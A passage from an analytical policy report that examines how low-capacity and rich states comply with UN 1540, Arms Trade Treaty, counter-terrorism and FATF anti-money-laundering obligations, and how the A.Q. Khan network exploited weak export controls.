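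A 2010 workshop in Ulan Bator brought in officials from Laos, Mongolia, Myanmar and North Korea. In the programme in the United Nations' *Information Note* (2010), one group of experts explained how to complete its assessment form and another explained its own matrix, which shows how little the committees had merged. North Korea has still not reported on resolution 1540. Of the other seven states that haven't, five are in the Dakar workshop's region and one is in the Gaborone workshop's. This doesn't prove that the workshops failed, because the states they did persuade to report are no longer on the list.

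Progress after that was slow. The UN Security Council's *Joint statement on cooperation between the Security Council Committees* (2013) still listed more joint work with non-reporting states as a future step. The 1540 Committee (2013) wanted a report from every state by the end of 2014. A year of letters and meetings had produced two reports, from Liberia and South Sudan.

Help with reporting was not necessarily what small states wanted most. The *Note verbale dated 8 November 2007 from the Permanent Mission of Tonga* (2007) lists the needs that eleven Pacific countries and Timor-Leste identified at a workshop in Fiji that year. Only Solomon Islands mentioned reporting. The others asked for help such as legal drafting and training for police and judges. The organisers had come to offer legal assistance, which must have influenced the answers.

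The North Korea committee accepts combined reports, but only on its own resolutions. Of the 670 reports it received, 154 covered more than one resolution. Combined reporting suits poor states, since nine of the ten low-income states that reported used it. Namibia covered six resolutions in a single document. But readers of these reports often can't tell which measure was meant to carry out which resolution.

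### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires reports every year, but only from states that chose to join. By late August 2026, its members had sent 70 of the 115 reports due on their arms imports and exports in 2025, or 61%, according to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), a presentation by the treaty's secretariat. The on-time rate was 41%. Members do somewhat better with the first report on their laws, which 94 of the 116 required to send it have sent.

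The secretariat now has 87% of the annual reports due for 2015, the first year. More than half of the fall from 87% to 61% comes from the extra decade that states have had to send in the old reports. At the treaty's next annual conference after 2015, the rate for that year was 72%. The equivalent rate dropped to 54% for 2017 and has since stayed between 54% and 64% in the years for which Nijs gives a figure. The reports have also become less useful to outsiders, because states withheld 30% of the 2025 reports from the public, compared with 8% for 2015.

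Efforts to make this report easier to file have had mixed results. The share of states using the secretariat's online form fell from 18% for 2018 to 8% for 2025. But the secretariat can also pass a state's report on to the UN disarmament office, so that the state doesn't have to send the same figures twice, and it did this with 41 reports for 2025, up from 31 for 2021.

Between March and August 2026, the secretariat also received eleven overdue annual reports, all from the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles. None of the three had sent a report on North Korea by October 2022. Five of the eleven came from Seychelles, a country of little more than 100,000 people, and the oldest of the eleven covered 2017. Whoever wrote them probably did several years' reports at once.

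## What do UN counter-terrorism assessments find in low-capacity states?

Almost every government has made it a crime to finance terrorism, but few low-capacity states have frozen a suspect's money, and many of their border officers cannot check travellers against a list of wanted people. The UN experts who found this had visited well over half of UN members, so they saw more than the documents that go into a 1540 matrix. However, they keep most of their findings confidential, and their last worldwide survey dates from 2021.

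### Visits by consent

The Counter-Terrorism Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit, monitors states' implementation of resolution 1373, and its expert body, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), carries out the assessments. CTED's *Assessments* explains that the experts first compile a desk survey of each state from information supplied by the government, international organisations and public sources. They show the survey only to that state, and can then visit if the government agrees. According to *Continuity Amid Change* (Bonnefont, Sarfati and Ipe, 2021), the visit leads to a report with recommendations, and the government has to approve the report before the committee adopts it. CTED sometimes returns to check on progress, and finished its second follow-up visit to Morocco in June 2019.

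Consent gives the experts access to ministries that might otherwise refuse to see them. It also means they meet local civil society groups only if the government allows it, so they may meet none, or only those friendly to the government. According to Fink's article in the Global Observatory, some reports appear long after the visit and some never do.

By September 2024 CTED had made 205 visits to 119 states. It knew the other 74 only from desk work. It had already made 181 visits to 117 states by late 2021, so the 24 visits it made over the next three years added only two new countries. At eight visits a year, CTED would need about 24 years to visit all 193 UN members once.

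Outsiders can check very little of this work. The UN published states' own reports on resolution 1373 from 2001 to 2006 but has kept later ones private, so journalists and researchers can no longer compare what a government tells the committee with what its courts and police do. Bonnefont and colleagues found that by 2021 only Finland had allowed full publication of a visit report. Several states now supply theirs on request, but Finland was still an exception in late 2025. Governments with few failings to hide have the least reason to refuse, so voluntary publication will reveal little about the states with the widest gaps.

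### The 2021 survey, duty by duty

The best public evidence is CTED's *Global survey of the implementation of Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2021), which combines visits and desk surveys with experts' professional judgement. It rarely names a state except to note progress. For example, it reports that five of East Africa's eleven financial intelligence units were not fully operational, without identifying them.

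The table compares three subregions where capacity is mostly low with Western Europe, where it is mostly high.

| | East Africa (11 states) | West Africa (15) | Pacific islands (12) | Western Europe (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate offence of financing terrorism | 10 | 15 | 11 | 24 |
| Law allows freezing without delay | 6 | 11 | None with a full mechanism | About 15 |
| Has frozen assets under resolution 1373 | 1 announced a freeze | 1 | 0 | Half of the 16 EU members, fewer of the other 8 |
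| Border officers connected to INTERPOL databases | 0 | Too few posts | 1 | 11 of the 16 EU members; 7 of the other 8 at some posts |
| Prosecution | Convictions in 4 states | Completed cases in at least 3 | No trials | 12 with enough capacity for complex cases |

Sixty of the 62 states have a terrorist financing offence, but the wording varies. The offence should cover money for a terrorist group even when nobody can link it to a particular attack. Eight of the 12 Pacific states provide for this, but only two of the 15 in West Africa do so explicitly. The need is greater in West Africa, where al-Qaida and Islamic State affiliates hold territory, than in the Pacific, where no island state has ever suffered a terrorist attack.

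Asset freezing is rare almost everywhere. Only one West African state had frozen assets under resolution 1373, and it did so because two other states asked it to. But half of the EU members in Western Europe, including at least two major financial centres, had also frozen nothing under the resolution, which a lack of staff can hardly explain. Some of these governments rely on the EU's common list and have no domestic power to add names. CTED also found that, twenty years after the resolution, governments still confused the freezes they must decide on themselves under resolution 1373 with those that the Security Council orders through its sanctions lists. This confusion supports Chayes and Chayes's view that unclear rules cause non-compliance.

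A state may also have frozen nothing because it has no terrorist money to freeze. A better test is whether its financial intelligence unit, which analyses banks' reports of suspicious transactions, could find such money if it were there. The six working units in East Africa lacked staff, funding and specialist training, and one state received only 11 reports about terrorist financing between 2012 and 2017. Two West African units analysed their reports by hand, and no Pacific unit was fully functional.

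The gap is widest at the border. All eleven East African states could reach the databases of INTERPOL, the international police organisation, through a national office, but none had connected the officers who check passports to them. Many border posts still recorded entries and exits on paper. In West Africa, CTED recommended supplying electricity to all land border crossings. In Western Europe, 11 of the 16 EU members had connected their front-line immigration checks to the databases.

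Low-capacity states do better on police cooperation, at least on the forms that need fewer resources. Every East African state belongs to the same association of police chiefs, and three took part in INTERPOL border operations that used databases their border posts normally lack. In the Pacific, Vanuatu has sent officers to work with the Australian police, and 28 locally staffed crime units share intelligence through a centre in Samoa. Those units deal with organised crime, however, and CTED knew of no Pacific state that had conducted a joint terrorism investigation with a foreign state. Even in Western Europe, only nine of the 24 states had conducted one.

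### Soldiers as detectives in the Sahel

In Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, terrorism cases can fail even when the law is in place and the government badly wants a conviction. Violence killed more than 6,600 civilians in the three countries in the year to October 2020. Each country has set up a specialised court unit and investigators, but they are mostly based in the capital, hundreds of kilometres from the attacks. Soldiers usually reach the scene first and are sometimes the only ones who do.

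The soldiers who detain suspects have no training in collecting evidence and may have no legal authority to do so. If they don't record where they caught a suspect and whether he was armed, the police who inherit the case much later have very little evidence. In one Sahel state, hundreds of cases ended in dismissal or acquittal, some after the suspects had spent years in detention. CTED blames these outcomes mainly on missing information about the arrest.

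One inexpensive part of the remedy is a form for soldiers to fill in when they capture someone. One Sahel state designed such a form, and a regional force fighting Boko Haram developed a similar one in 2018. But soldiers need training to fill it in properly, and the military police who should accompany them have often been absent. In one country, prosecutors depend on foreign support even to travel to the detainees and their files.

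Conviction figures can overstate how well a justice system works. A session of the Bamako court had tried 45 terrorism cases by early December 2020, convicting 62 people and acquitting 20, but 49 of those convicted were absent. Soldiers have since overthrown the governments of Burkina Faso and Niger, and CTED has published no newer survey showing what happened to the courts.

### Small, safe and unprepared

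The Pacific states are weak for a different reason. They have small populations, often hire foreigners to staff their attorney-general's offices, and have never tried a terrorism case. CTED thinks they probably lack the people and expertise to handle one. Building a specialised unit would take money from services that islanders use every day.

Small states can lack capacity even when they are rich, because money can buy software and foreign advisers but cannot give prosecutors a steady run of cases. CTED judged that only 12 of Western Europe's 24 states had enough capacity to prosecute complex terrorism cases. The main reasons in the rest were small prosecutors' offices and too few cases to learn from, especially in the region's many small states.

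Southern Africa shows the risk of waiting, because a low threat can rise faster than a state can train investigators. According to CTED, the subregion's governments had faced no direct attacks before 2017 and had concentrated on development. Then an insurgency spread in northern Mozambique, where 530,000 people had fled their homes by the end of 2020. All twelve states in the subregion now have a terrorist-financing offence, but their powers to freeze assets remain largely untested. Better financial laws would probably not have prevented the insurgency, so it is not strong evidence that the governments chose the wrong priorities.

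Most of CTED's explanations for failure concern capacity: staff, budgets, equipment, training and unstable governments. It also cites a lack of political will as one reason states fail to help one another with evidence and extradition. Because CTED needs a government's approval for each report, it has some reason to prefer explanations based on capacity.

### Do states act on the recommendations?

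No published figure shows how many of CTED's recommendations states carry out. In 2021 the Security Council asked CTED to review the impact of its visits and recommendations, but by November 2025 neither the public nor the wider UN membership had seen the result, according to the Global Observatory. Switzerland, Greece, the Philippines, South Africa, Qatar and the Maldives have voluntarily told the committee what they did in response to recommendations. These states chose which recommendations to discuss, and governments that did nothing are unlikely to volunteer.

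Information from the Sahel gives a partial picture of how states acted on one recommendation. After visits to three states in 2018, the committee advised each army to adopt standard procedures for securing evidence and to use the arrest forms more systematically. By 2021 one Sahel state had made some progress, but it was slow. The state was still drafting such procedures and needed help from the UN and the United States.

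Changes between surveys give broader but less conclusive evidence. According to the United Nations, the number of states that expressly criminalised incitement to terrorism rose from at least 76 in November 2015 to 112 in March 2021. Since the previous global survey, published in 2016, four more Southern African states had passed asset-freezing laws and three more West African states had set up specialised judicial or prosecution units. CTED's visits may have contributed, but the FATF's evaluators were asking for many of the same financial laws, and West African governments had their own reasons to act because the threat was growing.

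### More duties every few years

The Security Council has kept adding to states' counter-terrorism duties. Bonnefont and colleagues list 17 counter-terrorism resolutions it adopted under Chapter VII between October 2004 and March 2019. Most updated the al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions, but some created new duties for every state. Resolution 2178 (2014) dealt with people who travel abroad to fight for terrorist groups. Resolution 2396 (2017) required watch lists, fingerprints or other biometric data, and systems for analysing airline passengers' booking records. Resolution 2462 (2019) urged states to assess which parts of their economies terrorists might use to raise money.

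A state can therefore improve and still fall further behind. In 2021 only 53 states could use booking records, leaving 140 unable to meet a duty that did not exist in 2016. West African officials now have to plan for passenger data at the airport while some of their land crossings have no electricity. Rosand, Millar and Fink (2022) object in *Counterterrorism and the United Nations Security Council Since 9/11* that the Council expanded its demands without reviewing whether the earlier ones had reduced terrorism or how they had affected the communities concerned.

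Passing more laws can itself strain a state's capacity. CTED warned that vague definitions of terrorism stretch police and courts by bringing large numbers of people under investigation for conduct that the treaties do not require states to criminalise. Only three of the 12 Pacific states define terrorist acts in strict accordance with the treaties, and over half of the Western European states have definitions that are too imprecise. CTED also noted regular reports of extrajudicial killings and other abuses by security forces in West Africa during counter-terrorism operations. Judging states by counts of laws and prosecutions can reward misuse of terrorism laws, because a government that uses one against journalists may look active.

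### The case for CTED

In Fink's experience as a former CTED official, a visit makes ministries talk to one another about questions that none of them can answer alone, which matters most in a government with few specialists. This is a good answer to the charge that CTED merely produces paperwork. Most of the officials and experts whom Bonnefont and colleagues consulted valued the assessments on technical grounds, and there was strong support for keeping CTED's core work. Despite their criticism, Rosand and colleagues credit the Council's engagement with encouraging governments to make it harder for terrorists to travel and raise money.

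In her November 2021 *Presentation on the Global Implementation Survey 2021*, Elizabeth Joyce, a CTED section chief, argued in CTED's defence that it asks every state the same questions and that its global survey lets the public see progress over time. By the end of that year the Council had discontinued the survey. The comparable data are still in a password-protected portal that CTED launched in January 2021, but the public can no longer follow them. CTED's *20 Years, 20 Accomplishments* begins with the number of visits, which measures the experts' activity, not what changed afterwards.

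Secrecy also weakens the link between assessments and assistance. The committee gives no aid itself, and CTED's *What We Do* describes it as an intermediary that analyses states' needs and suggests possible donors. A donor who cannot read the assessment has to rely on the government's own account of its needs or commission another study. CTED has shared 52 visit reports with other UN bodies through a secure platform, about one for every four visits. In 2021, people whom Bonnefont and colleagues consulted were unsure whether the platform held full reports or only recommendations, and who was allowed to use them.

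Publishing the reports would be risky because some describe weaknesses that a terrorist could exploit, such as an unwatched border crossing, and because a government that feared publication might cancel the next visit. The committee could still publish less sensitive facts, such as how many recommendations each state had received and how many it said it had completed. Bonnefont and colleagues proposed something similar. The committee would keep a report's contents confidential if the state insisted, but would show how far it had got with each state it had visited.

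### A new mandate and less money

On 29 December 2025 the Council unanimously renewed CTED's mandate for three years, one year less than each of the previous two terms. The vote is the clearest sign of support from governments, including permanent members that agree on little else, but it leaves open how much CTED will be able to do. The Global Observatory reported that, before the renewal, the United States had asked the General Assembly's budget committee for deeper cuts to UN spending.

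The cuts still threatened UN counter-terrorism work in 2026. *Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN80 initiative, the organisation's cost-cutting and restructuring programme, as a source of uncertainty for the whole system. It also reports that the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, a separate body that runs training and other projects, has received more than $400 million in contributions since its creation in 2017. Dozens of UN bodies now have counter-terrorism mandates, compared with three in 2006.

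Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues argue that this funding lets donors' preferences shape the programmes, at the expense of human rights and countries' needs. CTED's assessments could correct some of that if donors read them. But if the budget cuts mean fewer visits while donors keep funding projects, the UN will know even less about which border posts its training has reached and whether they have electricity.

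## Why do poorer states pass the laws but score badly on results?

Poorer states do much better in the FATF's ratings for laws than in its ratings for results. Their lack of capacity explains a lot of the difference, but not all of it. Rich states with plenty of staff fail some of the same tests, and the FATF's method makes the difference look larger than it is. The poorest states also tend to lack many of the laws, which people who complain about paper compliance usually overlook.

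### How the FATF rates a country

The FATF's April 2022 stocktake describes its two rating scales. For technical compliance, assessors rate each of the 40 Recommendations, on matters such as whether financing terrorism is a crime and whether banks must identify their customers. For effectiveness, they rate 11 Immediate Outcomes, the results the laws should produce, such as convicting money launderers and confiscating their profits.

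| Rating for laws | Meaning | Rating for results | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | No shortcomings | High | Minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant | Minor shortcomings | Substantial | Moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant | Moderate shortcomings | Moderate | Major improvements needed |
| Non-compliant | Major shortcomings | Low | Fundamental improvements needed |

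The FATF counts the top two ratings as satisfactory on both its scale for laws and its scale for results. As written, the standard for results is easier to meet, because a country can need "moderate improvements" and still pass, while a law with "moderate shortcomings" fails.

Results are harder to prove. Assessors can read a law, but the country has to show them that its system works, given the risks it faces. A ministry that keeps poor records may get no credit for cases its officials handled.

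The assessors also update the two sets of ratings differently. After an evaluation, a country reports on its progress, and the assessors raise its ratings for laws as it amends them. The ratings for results nearly always stay the same until the next full evaluation, which may be ten years away. In a rare exception, assessors looked at Norway's results again in December 2019, five years after its evaluation, and raised the number of outcomes rated satisfactory from two to five.

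### The 2022 stocktake

According to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), satisfactory technical compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% by the end of 2021. The FATF describes this as the share of countries, but its chart shows an average across the ratings of 120 jurisdictions. The comparison is also rough because the FATF revised its Recommendations in 2012, but the new wording is unlikely to explain most of a 40-point rise. Only 21% of the ratings for results were satisfactory.

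Countries did worst on the measures that private businesses have to carry out. In 97% of the 120 jurisdictions, measures by banks, lawyers, estate agents and other firms to prevent money laundering had a low or moderate rating. Only 10% supervised those firms effectively.

FATF members, which are mostly rich, did better than countries that belong only to its regional bodies. They led by 12 points on laws (85% to 73%) and by 29 points on results (43% to 14%). The gap was widest on understanding and responding to risk, where 82% of FATF members and 19% of the others had a satisfactory rating. Membership is only a rough guide to wealth, because Brazil and South Africa are members and Monaco is not.

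Many governments left their risk assessments until shortly before they were evaluated. In a sample of 59 evaluations, nearly two-thirds of governments had finished their latest risk assessment within a year of the assessors' visit. For more than half, it was their first. The FATF says many had not had time to act on the findings. This timing is consistent with governments mainly trying to pass the evaluation.

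More recent figures show a similar pattern. *About the FATF*, a guide by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis, quotes a later FATF annual report as saying that technical compliance exceeds 75% in all major areas of the FATF's work. *AML Systems Gradually Improve, Big Challenges Remain* (Cheesley, 2025) reports that laws were gradually improving in 2025 but effectiveness remained low, according to the Basel AML Index, an independent ranking of money-laundering risk.

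### Malawi has better laws than Australia

The counts below show how many of the 40 Recommendations and 11 outcomes were rated satisfactory in three low-income countries and two rich ones. They come from the ratings table that the FATF (2025) issued on 16 January 2025.

| | Evaluation | Laws, at evaluation | Laws, January 2025 | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 2019 | 29 | 34 | 0 |
| Ethiopia | 2015 | 25 | 36 | 0 |
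| Burkina Faso | 2019 | 26 | 28 | 0 |
| Australia | 2015 | 24 | 30 | 5 |
| Luxembourg | 2023 | 39 | 39 | 5 |

All three low-income countries had more satisfactory laws than Australia when the assessors visited, so the later updates can't explain why Australia did better on results. The three countries' results also differed below the pass mark. Malawi was rated moderate on seven outcomes, meaning it achieved them "to some extent", while Ethiopia and Burkina Faso were rated moderate on only two each. The three countries' other ratings were all low.

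These three have unusually good laws for low-income countries. The fourteen low-income countries from Burkina Faso to Rwanda in the same alphabetical table had satisfactory ratings for about 21 of the 40 Recommendations on average, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had only seven. Of the fourteen countries' 154 ratings for results, none is high or substantial, 17 are moderate and 137 are low.

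Not all poor countries pass the laws. Ethiopia and Malawi have passed most of them, but Chad and the Central African Republic have not. Some of the fourteen will probably catch up, because their evaluations are recent and they have had little time to amend their laws. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* shows that the table has changed since January 2025, most recently in November 2026, so a few of these counts may already be too low.

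Bad record-keeping probably makes some of the results look worse than they are. Ten of the fourteen countries fail the Recommendation on keeping statistics, so they would struggle to show assessors how many suspicious transactions led to an investigation. Similarly, a state with few officials loses credit in the 1540 matrices for laws that nobody reported. But poor statistics are unlikely to account for 137 low ratings, because an assessor who interviews prosecutors will usually learn whether they have ever taken a money-laundering case to court.

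Mauritania, a lower-middle-income country, has one of the largest gaps between laws and results. It had five satisfactory laws in May 2018 and 35 in November 2021, but all 11 of its ratings for results are low. Those ratings date from 2018, before it passed the new laws, so they can't show whether the laws have made any difference.

Mauritania has amended many laws but has still not reported on resolution 1540, although writing a report is much easier. It had more reason to amend the laws, because the FATF can put a country on the grey list, while the 1540 Committee can only send reminders. This is good evidence for the enforcement view, at least as an explanation of why governments pass laws.

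### Does FATF attention lead to better results?

Researchers have tried to answer this question by building an "FATF Activity Score", which measures how much time and attention the FATF has given each economy. They compared the score with countries' technical compliance, effectiveness ratings and separate indicators of governance and crime prevention.

Researchers found that the FATF had concentrated on lower-middle-income countries and had spent the least time on rich ones, which generally hold and process the largest share of the world's illicit money. Its attention mostly produced better technical compliance. It had little correlation with effectiveness, governance or crime prevention.

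On a radar chart of a smaller economy's indicators, technical compliance extends so far beyond the others that the researchers call it a "rhino horn". Mauritania's chart would presumably show a large gap of this kind.

These findings are correlations. The FATF chooses to spend more time on countries with serious problems, so a simple comparison could hide some benefit of its work. Governance indicators also change slowly. But if FATF pressure had greatly improved results in smaller economies, the effectiveness ratings should show some sign of it, because they measure what the FATF is trying to improve.

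The researchers suggest that countries may have implemented the laws badly, or that the FATF may have been wrong to assume that meeting its standards would improve governance and reduce crime. The second explanation would be more serious for the FATF, because extra staff and training would then help countries meet the standards without reducing crime much. The researchers expect low-income countries to remain short of resources in the current round of evaluations. They think that better implementation in richer economies might do more good, but that a lack of political will is the main obstacle there.

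### Copying the form without the function

In *Looking Like a State* (2013), Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for what happens when institutions look right but don't work. The idea comes partly from biology. Some harmless snakes have the coloured bands of venomous ones, so predators leave them alone. A government agency can likewise survive by looking like a successful agency abroad, as long as the people who judge it go mainly by appearance.

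Suppose the hypothetical island from the first section has to set up a financial intelligence unit. Parliament passes an act, the government appoints a director, and the unit gets an office and a website. Foreign assessors can confirm all this in a few days, and the island's rating for laws improves.

Analysing bank reports well would take several more specialists, and the first good case might embarrass someone in the cabinet. Once the rating has improved, the finance minister has less reason to pay for those specialists. Because foreign visitors ask for the annual report, the director spends the year writing it instead of improving the analysis.

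This can happen even if everyone on the island is honest and the minister sincerely believes that the unit will learn to do its job. Pritchett and colleagues argue that such bodies can fail to improve because outsiders keep rewarding changes in form. They also warn of "premature load bearing", in which reformers give a new institution more work than it can handle. If a unit with two analysts receives thousands of reports, they will learn to file reports unread, and that habit may be hard to break even after the unit gets more people.

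African experience offers some support for this. *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a review by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, cites a 2022 report from the office of the UN's special adviser on Africa. According to that office, some countries rushed through legislation under threat of sanctions and later retreated from implementing it because they lacked political will, money and technical knowledge. The FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime partly blames the assessors, arguing in *FATF's Progress Under President Elisa de Anda Madrazo* that the international system has too often rewarded the existence of laws and institutions.

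In Burkina Faso, for example, assessors in 2019 found no shortcomings in the legal basis of the financial intelligence unit or in the powers of the police to investigate money laundering. But they gave the country low ratings for prosecuting money launderers, confiscating their profits and prosecuting people who finance terrorism. All these findings came from one evaluation, so the usual delay in updating the results did not cause the difference.

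But mimicry is hard to prove from ratings, because a country honestly building a system in stages will also have good laws and poor results at first. Burkina Faso has good reason to want convictions, since armed groups hold part of its territory. Its trouble with evidence from remote battlefields looks much more like a lack of capacity than a wish to impress assessors. Even Norway, with far more money and no war, took five years to go from two satisfactory outcomes to five.

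A second set of results from the same countries would help show whether they were building in stages or mostly copying the form. Only in the first case should results have improved ten years after the first evaluation. The FATF began a fifth round of evaluations in 2024, but its regional bodies move to the new method only after they finish their previous round, so most poor countries will be among the last to get new ratings. The new round should also give states less to gain from copying the form, because it puts more weight on results and follows up on specific actions.

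### Rich states fail too

Capacity doesn't fully explain the gap, because rich states do well on only some outcomes, such as cooperating with foreign investigators. Only 9% of all jurisdictions in the 2022 stocktake did well at revealing who really owns companies. Canada has a low rating for this outcome, while Ethiopia has a moderate one.

Ethiopian officials are probably no better than Canadian ones at tracing company owners. The FATF rates results against the risks a country faces, and foreigners have far more use for a Canadian shell company than for an Ethiopian one. Even so, Canada had the money and staff to run a register of owners, so its 2016 rating resulted largely from its own choices.

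Some of the world's largest economies have not even passed the laws on "gatekeepers", the lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents whose services can help hide money. According to AMLP Forum's *FATF publishes horizontal review of gatekeepers technical compliance related to corruption*, more than half of FATF members scored over 80% on these rules, but the seven that scored below 50% produce more than half of the world's GDP.

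In January 2025 Australia and China were both non-compliant with all three of the main Recommendations on professions such as lawyers and estate agents. Australia is able to draft a statute, and it had known about the problem since its 2015 evaluation. These professions usually dislike such rules and are well placed to lobby against them. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, since much of the benefit of complying would go to other countries.

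Small financial centres are harder to interpret. By January 2025 the Cayman Islands had satisfactory ratings for all 40 Recommendations and Monaco for 39, but neither had a satisfactory rating for any outcome. Both are rich, but their small populations may make it hard to find specialists. However, Bermuda also has fewer than 100,000 people, and it had seven satisfactory outcomes, more than Australia or Luxembourg. The Cook Islands, with about 15,000 people, had five.

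Bermuda may have done better than the Cayman Islands partly because it started earlier. It had 39 satisfactory laws when assessors evaluated it in 2020, while the Cayman Islands fell short on more than a dozen Recommendations in 2019. New laws take time to work, even in places that can afford to enforce them. But the Cayman Islands could have started sooner, since they had run a large financial industry for decades.

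Some poorer countries do very well on an outcome that matters to them. Honduras, a lower-middle-income country, has the highest rating for confiscating criminals' assets, the same as France and two levels above Luxembourg. Guatemala is rated above both Australia and Luxembourg for investigating and prosecuting money laundering. Both countries lie on major cocaine routes, so their governments have a strong reason to go after traffickers' money and can expect American help. A state with limited capacity can evidently do a few things well if it concentrates on them.

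This suggests that capacity limits how many outcomes a state can manage, while its interests affect which ones it works on. Capacity is probably the more important limit for the fourteen low-income countries, because their ratings are low on nearly everything, including problems that plainly threaten their own governments. Unwillingness better explains rich states' poor ratings, because the worst are often for rules that inconvenience their own businesses.

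A good rating does not guarantee that a country keeps out dirty money. The UK received the best rating of all in 2018 but remained an attractive hub for global illicit finance, according to *Opening the Door*, published by the London security think tank RUSI. A large financial centre may catch many more criminals than Malawi and still handle far more criminal money.

### Who checks a customer's identity?

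For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran an experiment that did not rely on the FATF's ratings. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards expect such firms to verify their customers' identities, so the researchers recorded whether each firm that replied asked for certified identity documents.

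They also varied the emails at random. Some came from apparently low-risk customers, and others from people whose background suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Because the emails were assigned at random, differences between the replies to each kind were probably due to the emails themselves.

In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in poorer countries followed the rules more often than firms in rich ones, and firms in tax havens followed them most often. The researchers estimated that a customer would have to approach about eight firms in rich countries before one offered an untraceable company, compared with about 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens.

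This is strong evidence that rich countries don't always carry out the rules better. Asking for a certified copy of a passport is cheap, so a firm in a poor country can do it as easily as one in London. Tax havens had also been under foreign pressure for years, which may be why their firms were the most careful.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what governments in poor countries can do. It tested private firms on a simple task that didn't require tracing money through several countries or proving a case in court. Firms that sell companies to foreigners by email are also unlikely to be typical of businesses in a low-income country. Many rich countries have since introduced registers of company owners, so the ranking may have changed.

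The researchers also tested whether firms broke the rules because they didn't know them. Some of their emails mentioned the international standards, but the firms that received these were no more likely to ask for identification. When the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, far fewer firms asked for certified documents. Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to have been the main problem for these firms, and training them on the rules would probably not have changed much.

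## How did the A.Q. Khan network use countries with weak export controls?

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between the late 1980s and 2003. His partners bought or made parts in some countries and shipped them through others. They mostly used busy trading economies with light controls rather than the poorest states. Firms in countries with strong export laws also took part.

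Khan built the network in the 1970s to buy equipment for Pakistan's uranium-enriching centrifuges and later turned it into an export business, according to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006). Its largest order came from Libya, which wanted 10,000 centrifuges. Each centrifuge had roughly 100 parts, so the order required about a million, and the network decided to have them made outside Pakistan.

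The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, investigated where the Libyan equipment came from. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists 13 countries whose companies or other bodies made or shipped it: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Only Pakistan was a low-income country at the time. Niger, one of the world's poorest countries, sold Libya uranium ore concentrate between 1978 and 1981, before Libya first met Khan.

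The network needed machine shops, frequent shipping and banks that moved large sums with little scrutiny, and very poor states have few of these. Albright and Hinderstein conclude that it looked for countries with enough industry to make the parts but with inadequate export laws or little knowledge of nuclear technology. Much of what Libya bought from the network was barely unpacked, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), and some analysts think the Libyan state lacked the capacity to use it, which may have limited the damage.

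### The cargo of the BBC China

The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) gives the fullest public account of how one consignment was ordered and made. The police relied partly on information from B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who was Khan's main middleman. They also had some reason to clear a Malaysian company, so their conclusions about who knew what should be read with some caution.

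In 2001 Tahir planned to have the parts made in Turkey, but then took the order to Malaysia, where he had permanent residence through his wife. He presented it to SCOPE, a precision engineering firm, as work for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE's factory in Shah Alam had about 30 permanent staff. In April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation, SCOPE hired Urs Tinner as a technical consultant. Tinner's Swiss father had been supplying Khan for decades.

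SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. The metal was not controlled, so the purchase raised no concern. Tinner took back his drawings whenever the factory finished a part, and told the staff he was protecting trade secrets. Between December 2002 and August 2003, the factory sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai. The police found no document at SCOPE that mentioned Libya.

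In Dubai, the last shipment was transferred to the BBC China, a German-owned ship. According to a press report summarised by the security news site OODA Loop, someone in Dubai relabelled the cargo "used machinery", but the Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004) reported that the cargo was missing from the ship's manifest. In either case, even an honest customs officer could not have identified the cargo from the documents.

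American and British intelligence agencies knew about the cargo because the CIA had penetrated the factory. They told the German government, which contacted the ship's owner. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the owner sent instructions to the captain shortly after the ship left the Suez Canal. An American warship escorted the BBC China to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. The ship reached Taranto in southern Italy on 4 October 2003, and officials there gave the captain the numbers of the five containers they wanted.

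The searchers missed another container of centrifuge parts, which stayed on board and reached Libya in March 2004, according to an inspectors' report obtained by the Guardian and described in the Mail & Guardian. Albright and Hinderstein add that the searchers also failed to intercept many Turkish-made parts. Tahir told the police that he sent Turkish electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure without any trouble.

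The seizure depended on a spy and a cooperative shipping company. Customs checks had not stopped any of the factory's four shipments on their way to or through Dubai. A better law in Dubai would have let officers hold the containers, but officers would still have needed a tip to know which ones to hold.

### Missing laws in Malaysia and Dubai

Export controls traditionally apply to companies that send their own country's goods abroad. They work less well when goods only pass through a country, because the sender and the buyer may both be foreign. They can miss brokers completely, because a broker can arrange a sale between two other countries without handling the goods.

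Malaysia's first problem was controlling goods made to order. Its atomic energy law did not cover the seized parts, so the police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. A longer list of controlled goods might not have helped much, because experts at two Malaysian nuclear agencies could not confirm what the parts were for when the police showed them photographs. A factory that works from a customer's drawings may know even less. Checking the end use would have meant asking the Dubai company who the final recipient was, and the company could have lied.

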